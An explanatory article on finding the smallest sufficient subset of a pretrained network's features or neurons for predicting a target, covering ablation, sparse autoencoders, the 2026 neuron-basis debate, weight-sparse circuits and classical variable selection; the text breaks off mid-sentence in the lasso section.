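# Finding the smallest part of a pretrained network that still predicts a target signal

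## What it means to find the smallest sufficient part of a network

A pretrained neural network has weights already fitted to a large task, such as sorting photographs into a thousand categories, and people reuse it for other purposes. It computes thousands of intermediate numbers between its input and output. Researchers often find that these numbers also predict something else, such as the grammatical role of a word or the activity of a brain cell, and that a small share of them predicts it nearly as well as all of them together. Pruning means removing the rest. People prune to save memory and computing time, and in the hope of learning how the prediction comes about, since a dozen numbers are easier to study than several thousand. How much they can learn about the mechanism from what remains depends on what they removed and what they checked afterwards.

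A study of the monkey brain gives a concrete case. Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, recorded from regions of the macaque temporal lobe that respond more strongly to bodies than to objects, while the animals looked at 475 pictures of a computer-drawn macaque. They ran the same pictures through ResNet-50, an image-classification network, and stopped at a late layer. ResNet-50 is here the backbone, the pretrained network whose features the model uses, and it stays frozen: fitting the neural data changes none of its weights. Its layers consist of filters. Each filter slides a small pattern of weights over the maps from the layer below and produces a new map, which shows where in the picture the pattern occurs. From each map in the chosen layer the model takes one number, at a location it learns for the recording site. These numbers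 are the features *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ. (The word covers any single number or map that a backbone computes.) The readout is a weighted sum of them,

ŷ = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ,

with weights fitted so that ŷ comes close to the target signal, in this case the response at one recording site. If *w*ᵢ is zero, a change in feature *i* leaves the predicted response where it was. Lappe and colleagues conclude that one can ignore such features when asking what drives the neuron, and they add the proviso that the model must fit perfectly. No real model does.

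### The formal problem

Write *F* for the set of all *n* features, *S* for a subset of them, and *L*(*S*) for the loss of the model that keeps only *S*, that is, its average error on inputs held back from the fitting. The analyst also chooses a tolerance ε, the extra loss that is acceptable. The problem is then to

minimise |*S*| subject to *L*(*S*) ≤ *L*(*F*) + ε.

If the full model's predictions correlate with the recorded responses at 0.60 and the analyst will accept a drop of 0.02, the smallest sufficient part is the smallest subset of features that still reaches 0.58. A list of *n* zeros and ones, called a mask, records which of the *n* features are in the subset. The subset may change if the analyst chooses a different loss, set of inputs or tolerance.

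The problem has other versions. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, fix the number of parameters and minimise the change in loss. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, set an absolute loss, usually 0.15, and look for the smallest part of a language model that reaches it. A single curve of the lowest attainable loss at each size would give the answers to all these versions.

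Nobody can compute that curve by trying every subset. Each feature is either in or out, so *n* features have 2ⁿ subsets. Twenty features give about a million, which is manageable. But VGG-16, an image network that Molchanov and colleagues pruned, has 4,224 feature maps, and 2⁴²²⁴ has 1,272 digits. Even when the subset's size is known in advance, the search can take too long. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten features from a thousand, and trying them all at a million a second would take about eight billion years.

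A cleverer exact method is unlikely to make the general search fast either. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that many versions of the search are NP-hard in multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network. An algorithm that solved every instance of an NP-hard problem in reasonable time could also be used to solve many other problems with no known fast algorithm. The search remains hard even when the small part only has to match the full network on a single input, or when the network is shallow. Practical methods therefore take shortcuts, ranking features by an importance score or learning the mask by gradient descent. They return the smallest subset they find, but a smaller sufficient one may exist.

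### Three places to cut

In the macaque model, the simplest cut is at the readout. Setting *w*ᵢ to zero removes feature *i* from the sum but doesn't change what the backbone computes.

A deeper cut removes a whole filter from the backbone or, in a network without convolutions, a whole neuron. *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets* (2016)

 describes what goes with it: the map that the filter produces, and every kernel in the next layer that reads this map. A kernel is the small grid of weights, often 3 by 3, that a filter applies to one incoming map, so a filter that reads 100 maps contains 100 kernels.

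The finest level of pruning sets individual weights to zero. This can leave every filter in place but with some of its weights removed, a pattern that *Loss-Aware Feature-Map Pruning in Convolutional Neural Networks Using Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) describes as irregular sparsity. In *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) chose to prune kernels, which are larger than single weights but smaller than filters, because each kernel is a connection in a diagram of which filter feeds which. For one filter in the third layer of AlexNet, an image network from 2012, they cut the 12,864 kernels leading up to it to 13, and its activations on 2,000 images stayed highly correlated with the originals.

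Keeping ten per cent means something different at each of these places. For example, a small network might take a three-channel colour image as input and have two convolutional layers, each with 100 filters and 3-by-3 kernels. The first layer would have 100 × 3 × 9 = 2,700 weights and the second 100 × 100 × 9 = 90,000. A readout would take one number from each of the 200 filters.

| What the analyst keeps | Features in the readout | First-layer filters the prediction depends on | Convolutional weights the prediction depends on |
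|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the readout weights in each layer | 20 | 100 | 11,700 |
| 10% of the filters in each layer | 20 | 10 | 1,170 |
| 10% of the single weights | up to 200 | up to 100 | 9,270 |

After readout pruning, 90 first-layer filters have no weight in the sum, but the ten remaining second-layer filters still take input from all of them. Hussain and Uludag (2025), in *BOLDREAMS*, similarly point out that in models that predict brain-scanner responses from several layers of an image network, a filter outside the readout may contribute strongly to a later filter inside it. A pruned readout therefore shows how few features the final sum needs, but not how much of the network is needed to compute them.

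When a part is cut from inside the backbone, later layers still need some input in its place. Ablation replaces a feature's value with zero, its mean, or its value on another input. Suppose a feature varies between 4 and 6 around a mean of 5, and a later unit doubles it and subtracts 10. The unit's total normally lies between −2 and 2. Zero ablation moves it to −10, far outside that range, while mean ablation sets it to 0 and removes only the variation. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses mean ablation for similar reasons, after zero ablation gave noisy results. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) argues that the ablation method partly defines which circuit is best. If the analyst refits a linear readout after the cut, the choice of constant makes no difference, because the intercept absorbs it.

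Researchers can choose whether to refit the weights that remain after pruning. Hamblin and colleagues don't refit them. Each weight either keeps its value or becomes zero, so whatever they find was already in the network. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) reports an experiment with refitting, on networks with 4,096 hidden neurons. The experimenters removed all neurons outside a small active set, froze the remaining ones and refitted only the readout. In one task, ReLU and GELU networks returned to nearly their original test error after this refit, whereas two gated designs had lost almost nothing even before it. The surviving neurons in the ReLU and GELU networks therefore held enough information, but the old readout weights no longer suited them.

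### From compression to interpretation

Pruning began mainly as a way to make networks smaller. In 1988 Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, removed whole units from small networks. Soon afterwards Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, deleted about 1,500 of the 2,578 parameters of a digit-reading network and, after retraining, lost almost no performance. They wanted faster networks that generalised better from limited data. Some early researchers also wanted to understand networks. Mozer and Smolensky hoped to describe a network by a few "rules", and Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, listed rule extraction among the uses of their method. With deep learning, size became the pressing concern again. Vadera and Ameen (2021), in *Methods for Pruning Deep Neural Networks*, trace much of the modern work to a 2015 study by Han and colleagues,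 which cut the number of weights in AlexNet by a factor of nine. Several groups then used pruning for interpretation. Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2021), in *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks with Applications in Interpretability*, pruned filters so that a person would have fewer to examine. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) searches a language model for a subnetwork, the model with a mask applied, that performs a linguistic task. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, prune to isolate circuits, which are subnetworks proposed as the part that carries out one behaviour.

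### Targets inside and outside the network

Some targets are quantities the network itself computes. Hamblin and colleagues used the activation of one filter. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-2 small, an early language model, sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to somebody. Their target was the difference between the model's scores for the two names as the next word.

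Other targets come from outside the network: a label people have given a picture, a linguistic property such as a word's part of speech, a brain response, or a human judgement of how alike two images look. A probe is a readout fitted to test whether a network's features carry such a property. The category a network assigns to a picture is an inside target, unlike the correct category. This distinction matters because a pruned network can match the correct labels as often as the full network does but make mistakes on different pictures.

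What an intervention can test depends on whether the target is inside the network. If it is, the analyst can ablate a feature, run the network again and see whether the target changes. When the target is a monkey neuron's response, ablating a feature of ResNet-50 changes only the prediction, by an amount that the readout weight already determines. An experimenter can still intervene on the stimulus. Lappe and colleagues used their fitted models to pick new object pictures for each site and then recorded the responses. Success in such a test supports the model's predictions on new images, but does not establish that the brain computes the same features.

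Outside targets can also be noisy. A frozen network normally gives the same activation each time it receives the same input, but the responses of a neuron or a human rater vary. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach given that variation. If half the variance of a recorded response repeats across presentations, a perfect model would correlate with single responses at √0.5, or about 0.71, and a model at 0.60 has reached 85 per cent of the ceiling. *A multi-scale information geometry reveals the structure of mutual information* (2026) lists raw correlations beside noise-corrected ones for this reason. In pruning, noise also makes a real difference between two subsets harder to detect.

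### Sufficient, necessary, minimal, minimum

Suppose the target is *y* = *u* + *v*, where *u* and *v* are unrelated quantities, and a backbone supplies three features: *x*₁ = *u*, *x*₂ = *v* and *x*₃ = *u* + *v*.

A subset is sufficient if it predicts the target within the tolerance on its own. Here {*x*₃} and {*x*₁, *x*₂} are sufficient, as is any larger subset that contains either. The set of all features is always sufficient, as Adolfi and colleagues note of whole networks, so sufficiency is informative only when the subset is small. A sufficient subset is minimal if removing any member would make it insufficient. Both {*x*₃} and {*x*₁, *x*₂} are minimal. The minimum is the smallest sufficient subset, which here is {*x*₃}.

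A feature is necessary if the remaining features can't stay within the tolerance without it. None of the three features is necessary, because *x*₁ and *x*₂ together are sufficient without *x*₃, and *x*₃ is sufficient on its own. The minimum subset therefore contains no necessary feature. If the target also included a third quantity, *t*, that only a fourth feature carried, that feature would be necessary and would appear in every sufficient subset. Adolfi and colleagues similarly define necessary circuits as the units that all minimal sufficient circuits share.

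Whether a feature is necessary also depends on refitting. A readout that puts all its weight on *x*₃ fails when *x*₃ is removed, unless it is refitted. So *x*₃ is necessary to that readout, but not to predicting *y* from these features. Gao and colleagues tested sufficiency and necessity separately, without refitting the network's weights. Mean-ablating everything outside their circuits preserved performance on the tasks, and ablating only the circuits severely damaged it.

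Adding a feature to a linear readout never worsens its fit to the training data, but restoring a part to a network with fixed weights can make the network perform worse. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) illustrates this with three components joined by exclusive or, an operation that returns 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The output should equal an input *b*. One component carries *b*, and the other two each carry a second input, *a*. Together they give the right output because the two copies of *a* cancel. Removing any one component breaks the result, but removing both copies of *a* leaves a single component that works. A search that tests one removal at a time can therefore stop at three components when one is enough. Hadad and colleagues call the set of three "locally minimal" and reserve "subset-minimal" for circuits where removing any part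 or group of parts breaks the result.

Even a true minimum may not be unique. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network to tell eastbound from westbound toy trains by seven features, then trimmed its inputs to two. Two of the 21 possible pairs solve the task: long car with triangular load, and open car with white wheels. Each of the 100 runs ended at one of these pairs. The pairs share no feature, so no single feature is necessary, and one run doesn't reveal that the other pair exists.

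## Choosing the features to select from

Every search for a smallest subset starts from a list of candidate features. These are usually the pretrained network's own neurons, since they are already available, but they can also be weighted sums of neurons or features that a second network has learned from the first. Predicting the same target may take fifteen features from one list but only one from another.

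Suppose a layer has 16 neurons whose activations *x*₁, …, *x*₁₆ vary independently, each with a variance of 1, and the target is

*y* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₁₆) / 4.

Each of the sixteen neurons contributes (1/4)² = 1/16 to the variance of *y*, so that variance is also 1. A readout limited to *k* neurons does best by giving each a weight of 1/4, and it then explains *k*/16 of the variance. Fourteen neurons explain 87.5 per cent and fifteen explain 93.75, so explaining at least 90 per cent takes fifteen neurons. But the list could also include the direction (1/4, 1/4, …, 1/4). A direction is a set of weights, one per neuron, and its feature is the weighted sum of the activations. Here that sum is *y*, so this one feature explains all the variance.

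Neurons can also be the better features to select from. The analyst could replace the neurons with 16 new features, each of which adds up all the neurons with weights of +1/4 or −1/4, and choose the signs so that the new features are uncorrelated. If the target is *x*₁ alone, one neuron is enough, but each new feature explains only a sixteenth of the target, so explaining 90 per cent of it again takes fifteen features.

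An analyst who picks the direction after seeing the target can always reduce the count to one feature, because any linear readout is itself a direction. The full macaque readout, with a weight on every filter, would then count as a single feature. The count is informative only if the analyst chose the candidate features without using the target. Even then, it leaves out how many neurons are needed to compute a learned feature, and computing the direction in the example still takes all sixteen.

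### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Researchers began to learn new features because single neurons often looked like mixtures of unrelated concepts. In InceptionV1, an image network, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) argued from cases like this one that neurons are the wrong units to study. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap.

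Two neurons can represent three concepts if the concepts are assigned the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. When only the first concept is present, the activations are 1 and 0. Their dot product with each direction is 1 for the first concept and −0.5 for the other two, so if later units set negative values to zero, only the first concept remains. When the first two concepts occur together, the activations add up to 0.5 and 0.87, and each of the two concepts scores only 0.5. The method therefore works well when concepts rarely occur together.

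The overlap also affects selection. If exactly one of the three concepts is present at a time, with equal probability, a linear readout for the second concept can explain 75 per cent of its variance from the second neuron alone. Explaining the rest takes both neurons, although the network represents the concept with one direction.

A sparse autoencoder tries to find such directions. It is a second, smaller network that people train on the activations of the backbone. From a vector of activations **x** it computes a longer vector of features **f**, and from these it rebuilds **x**:

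**f** = ReLU(*W*ₑ**x** + **b**ₑ),  **x̂** = *W*_d**f** + **b**_d.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. In the basic version, training minimises

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(|*f*₁| + |*f*₂| + … + |*f*ₘ|).

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second pushes most features to zero on any one input. The constant λ sets the balance between them. For the two neurons above, an autoencoder with three features could learn the three directions, and only one feature would then be active whenever only one concept was present. Real autoencoders are much larger, typically with millions of features according to Gao and colleagues.

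*Methodological disaster zone*, a critique from Stanford, raises two difficulties with this design that matter for pruning. The first is that the pressure towards sparsity means the autoencoder always loses some information. If the target depends on that information, no subset of the features is sufficient, however large. The second is that the training conditions do not determine the features uniquely, even when the reconstruction is perfect. A second autoencoder may therefore produce different features, and so a different smallest subset. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists instability across random seeds among the method's failure modes.

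Learned features can also be weighted sums of a few neurons that tend to be active together. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) finds such features by factorising a layer's activations. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, they worked better than autoencoder features for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations along a feature. An analyst who uses them can report the size of the selected part both in features and in neurons.

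### Probes that may use only k features

To measure whether a concept has its own neuron, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) trained sparse probes, linear classifiers that may use only *k* neurons, and varied *k*. If a probe with one neuron does about as well as a probe with many, that neuron carries most of the information a linear probe can use. If accuracy keeps climbing as *k* grows, the information is spread across neurons, as in the sum of 16 neurons. The study covered more than 100 properties of text, in ten categories, in seven language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers represented many properties through small combinations of polysemantic neurons, while middle layers seemed to have dedicated neurons for broader properties of the context. On average, larger models needed fewer neurons per property, though this did not hold for every property.

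If autoencoders recover the concepts a model uses, a probe on a few of their features should beat an ordinary probe, especially when training data are poor. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this in 2025 on 113 yes-or-no classification datasets. They made the task difficult in four ways: few training examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. They compared the autoencoder probes with standard methods, such as logistic regression, applied to the model's raw activations.

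A method may do best on some datasets by luck, so Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether adding autoencoder probes to an analyst's standard methods improves results. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score, once from the standard methods alone and once with the autoencoder probes added. The autoencoder probes came first on some datasets, but adding them did not consistently improve results.

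This result counts against the idea that autoencoders find features better suited to prediction in general. It is weaker evidence about size, because logistic regression could use every activation in the layer, while an autoencoder probe that performs equally well uses far fewer features. Whether that makes the probe smaller depends on whether we also count the neurons behind each feature.

### The return to neurons

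In 2026 several researchers argued that the field had given up on neurons too early. The most widely discussed argument was Nick Cammarata's October essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped produce the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, but he now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. He retrained the network with the same size and training data but later improvements in architecture, and 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

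He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons causes superposition, the small versions should have mixed unrelated things the most. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a large network had several. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report on the essay, describes his new interpretation that the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape found in both.

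A "neuron pole" is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. He argues that many apparent mixtures come from the way a neuron develops during training. One neuron first detected the string "iy", later "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which contains neither string. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call its inputs unrelated. He presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on what is accepted as a single job.

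*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) examines what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer adds its results to a running vector called the residual stream. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron adds the word "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer.

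These findings make it easier to say what a selected neuron does, but they don't make the selection small. Each of the sixteen neurons in the earlier example could have a single, clear function, and predicting the target would still require fifteen of them. Shone and Dunlap report that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, even though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact.

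Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits made of neurons from a transformer's MLP blocks are as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. MLP blocks are the parts of each layer that process one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, a circuit of about 100 neurons was enough to control the model's behaviour.

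Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, measured the model's behaviour as a whole. Their model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLP blocks, called experts. They removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations on each pass, and text-prediction loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Using these descriptions, a second model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. Tigges and colleagues add that some neurons really are polysemantic.

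The strongest activations belong to different neurons on different tokens, so the 7.8 per cent that remain do not form the fixed subset that the formal problem requires. A single mask for all inputs would have to include every neuron that matters on any of them, which could be a much larger share.

The most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), uses the neuron researchers' own measure. It keeps the limit of 2.9 per cent extra loss and counts how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to stay within it. In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose about twentyfold. The number rose with model size in every dense (not mixture-of-experts) family.

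| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The low figure for Goodfire's model also depends on leaving out a shared expert that is active on every token. inneratom-ai found that with that expert included, the same rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons, and ranking all of them together needs 12 per cent. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorts the tokens before they reach the neurons. The group has not yet checked for this in the model that Tigges and colleagues used.

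Other critics doubt that the evidence supports the general claim. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of a leading model's workings. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* also provides contrary evidence from AlexNet, an image network. It finds that the network's principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, account for its function more completely than its neurons do and are easier to interpret. However, AlexNet is an old design, and Cammarata claims that newer architectures have cleaner neurons.

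A controlled experiment in *Revenge of Monosemanticity* supports the point about architecture. Small networks learned from data in 25 clusters, with a different direction predicting the target in each cluster. A network's active neurons are the smallest set that accounts for 99.9 per cent of total importance. With the older ReLU activation function, about 3,879 of the 4,096 hidden neurons are active. With the same data and target, about 249 are active under SwiGLU, a gated design of the kind that Qwen models use.

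The two sides are partly measuring different things. Explaining everything Gemma 3 27B predicts would mean accounting for 286,000 neurons on a single token, however clear each one was. For one narrow target, Arora and colleagues' figure of about 100 neurons is more relevant. Whoever is right about superposition, training fixed the neurons before anyone chose the target, and removing one involves no imperfect reconstruction, so neurons are reasonable to try first. If the smallest subset of neurons is still large, learned features may give a smaller one, and the analyst can then report both counts.

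Learned readouts also still have an advantage when accuracy matters most. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons that detect harmful text without training anything on labelled examples. The neurons did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than trained classifiers.

### Training a network for small circuits

One can also train a network whose own neurons give small circuits, rather than look for better features in a finished network. Gao and colleagues did this by training small transformers, similar in design to GPT-2, on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. After every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, starting with all weights in use and gradually lowering the number kept. In the sparsest models about one weight in a thousand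 is non-zero. Each neuron can then exchange information with only a few channels of the residual stream (the individual numbers in that running vector), which makes it hard for the model to spread a concept over many channels.

To test whether the circuits were smaller, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of Python code. In one task, it has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. In another, it has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task they then searched for the smallest circuit with an average loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86 per cent for the right continuation.

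The units of selection, which they call nodes, are single neurons, single channels inside the attention mechanism, and single points where a layer takes a number from the residual stream or adds one to it. Each node *i* has a mask parameter τᵢ between −1 and 1. If τᵢ is positive the node stays in the circuit, and if it is negative the search mean-ablates the node, using its mean over the training text. The same mask applies to every prompt and every token. The search minimises

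task loss + *c* × (number of nodes with τᵢ > 0),

where *c* sets the price of a node.

Gradient descent can't minimise this directly because the mask jumps from 0 to 1 at τᵢ = 0 and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Gao and colleagues keep the jump when they run the model but use the slope of a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, when they compute the gradient. With the sigmoid 1/(1 + *e*^(−τ/0.1)), for example, the slope is 2.5 at τ = 0 and only about 0.07 at τ = 0.5, so training acts mostly on nodes that are close to entering or leaving the circuit. A final search adjusts the number of nodes until the loss just meets the target. Hard-concrete masks, a common alternative, use random gates to avoid the zero gradient.

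This method found much smaller circuits than ranking nodes by their gradients did. On average across the tasks, circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than in a dense model with equal loss on the training text. The main measure of circuit size was the number of edges, meaning non-zero weights that connect two nodes of the circuit. This measure favours sparse models, because ten nodes that take input from ten others have 100 edges in a dense model but may have only a dozen in a sparse one. Part of the 16-fold difference may therefore reflect fewer connections per node rather than fewer nodes.

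The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, which is small enough to describe completely. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Attention heads are components that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there. The model produces a double mark if the copied value is positive and a single mark if it is negative. This task uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect the circuit's two neurons and two attention channels to the rest of the network.

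Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detections over all preceding tokens, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. If the model works this way, it should misclassify long nested lists. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but in forty tokens they give 0.05, below the 0.1 from a single bracket in ten. The unpruned model did make this mistake on long nested lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. This confirmed prediction about the whole network is better evidence about mechanism than the circuit's low loss on the task used to select it.

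The two circuits also needed work by hand. Gao and colleagues interpreted three tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day of a researcher's time on each. The pruning method's output was sufficient but not minimal, because it included some nodes with almost no effect, which they removed by hand. In their test of necessity, removing all the circuit's nodes together did severe damage. This rules out a working backup elsewhere in the network, but it doesn't show that each node is necessary.

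At a fixed total number of parameters, sparser weights give smaller circuits but worse predictions of text. Making the model larger improves this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters. Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of equal ability, both to train and to run, so nobody is likely to build a leading model this way.

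They therefore also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. Each layer has a bridge, a pair of maps that convert the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. They trained the sparse model and the bridges so that a run could start in one model, switch at a bridge and finish in the other with nearly the same predictions as the dense model's.

In one test they gave the models a string with double quotation marks. They changed the one channel in the sparse model that represents the type of mark, and used the bridge to turn this into a change in the dense model's activations. This steeply raised the dense model's probability of closing with a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These experiments, on four-layer models, show that the sparse model's feature corresponds to something the dense model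 responds to, but not that the dense model has an equally small circuit. The bridge maps one channel in the sparse model to a direction across many activations in the dense one, so it is in effect another sparse autoencoder, whose features are the channels of a working language model.

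## Selecting features for a linear readout

Once the analyst has a list of candidate features, they need to find a small subset whose weighted sum still predicts the target. Statisticians call this variable selection, and most of the methods were developed before they were used on neural networks. The methods differ in how much computing they need and in which subsets they miss. An example with three features is enough to show most of these differences.

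Let *a* and *b* be unrelated quantities, each with a variance of 1, and let the target be *y* = *a* + *b*. The backbone supplies

*f*₁ = *a*,  *f*₂ = *b*,  *f*₃ = *a* + *b* + *e*,

where *e* is noise with a variance of 0.5. The measure of fit is *R*², the share of the target's variance that the best readout from a subset explains. For a single feature, *R*² is its squared covariance with the target divided by the product of the two variances. For *f*₃ this gives 2² / (2.5 × 2) = 0.80.

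| Subset | *R*² |
|---|---|
| *f*₁ alone, or *f*₂ alone | 0.50 |
| *f*₃ alone | 0.80 |
| *f*₃ with *f*₁, or *f*₃ with *f*₂ | 0.83 |
| *f*₁ and *f*₂ | 1.00 |
| All three | 1.00 |

The smallest subset that reaches an *R*² of 0.75 is {*f*₃}, but the smallest that reaches 0.95 is {*f*₁, *f*₂}. These subsets have no feature in common, so a method that only adds features can't find both, because its larger subset always contains its smaller one.

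### Adding and removing one feature at a time

The method that takes the least compute scores each feature separately and keeps the top *k*, which requires one correlation per feature. Some rankings ignore the target and score a filter by how much its activation varies. In the example, ranking by correlation puts *f*₃ first, which is right at 0.75, but at 0.95 this method needs all three features. Ranking also ignores overlap, so an exact copy of *f*₃ would take second place and add nothing. And it misses features that only help in combination. Suppose the backbone also supplied *f*₄ = *e*. This feature is uncorrelated with the target and would rank last, yet *f*₃ − *f*₄ equals the target.

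Forward selection would find *f*₄. It starts with no features, and at each step it tries adding each remaining feature to those already chosen and keeps the one that raises *R*² most. With *f*₃ in place, adding *f*₄ brings *R*² to 1. If *f*₄ were not available, forward selection would take *f*₃, then *f*₁ for an *R*² of only 0.83, and finally *f*₂, without ever removing *f*₃. Choosing 20 features from 2,048 requires about 41,000 small fits, which take little compute.

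Yao, Wen and colleagues (2023), in *High-dimensional topographic organization of visual features in the primate temporal lobe*, used forward selection on brain scans of three macaques. Their 21 candidate features were mostly familiar properties, such as curvature, colour and whether a picture contains an animal. To make the candidates comparable with each brain location's preferences, they expressed both as directions in a 25-dimensional space derived from a late layer of the backbone, AlexNet. To decide when to stop adding features, they fitted the chosen ones to preferences estimated from half of the data and compared the fit with the other half. A set of seven did best, including animacy, the presence of humans, two bands of spatial frequency (how fine the detail in a picture is) and whether shapes are stubby or spiky.

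Those seven features explained only about 56 per cent of what the noise ceiling allows, but forward selection stopped there because none of the other features on the list improved the prediction. When Yao and colleagues added two directions computed from the part of the brain data that the seven features had left unexplained, the figure rose to 82.5 per cent. Because those two directions come from the target itself, the count of nine is not comparable with the count of seven.

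Backward elimination works in the opposite direction. It fits all the features and repeatedly drops the one that matters least. For a least-squares readout, dropping feature *i* raises the mean squared error by

*w*ᵢ² × *v*ᵢ,

where *v*ᵢ is the part of the feature's variance that the other remaining features can't predict. One fit per step is therefore enough. In the example the full readout has weights of 1, 1 and 0, so *f*₃ goes at no cost. Dropping *f*₁ next would raise the error by 1² × 1 = 1, which is half the variance of the target. Backward elimination therefore stops at {*f*₁, *f*₂}. At 0.95 this is the minimum. At 0.75 it is minimal, since neither feature can go, but it is twice the size of the minimum, {*f*₃}, which the method discarded at the first step.

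The method also needs more inputs than features. Otherwise many different sets of weights fit the training data perfectly, and the first removals are arbitrary. Pretrained networks commonly have more features than there are inputs to fit. Lappe and colleagues fitted their macaque readouts to 475 pictures, while the last stage of ResNet-50 produces 2,048 feature maps.

Forward and backward steps can be combined. In the example, a search that adds features until it reaches the required *R*², then removes any that aren't needed to maintain it, gives the right answer at both tolerances. *Stability Selection* (Meinshausen and Bühlmann, 2008) mentions a forward-backward search of this kind that provably finds the right set under weak conditions, given enough data.

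### The lasso

The lasso fits all the weights at once and charges for their size. After rescaling every feature to a variance of 1, it minimises

½ × mean of (*y* − ŷ)² + λ(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + … + |*w*ₙ|).

A weight stays at exactly zero as long as the covariance between its feature and the remaining error is below λ, because moving it would add more to the penalty than it takes off the error. Lowering λ step by step lets more features in. The problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and finding the solutions for all values of λ takes about as much computation as one ordinary regression, according to Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*. The lasso also works when there are more features than inputs.

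In the three-feature example, *f*₃ enters when λ falls to 1.26, its covariance with the target after rescaling. The other two features enter together at 0.54. From there on the weights are

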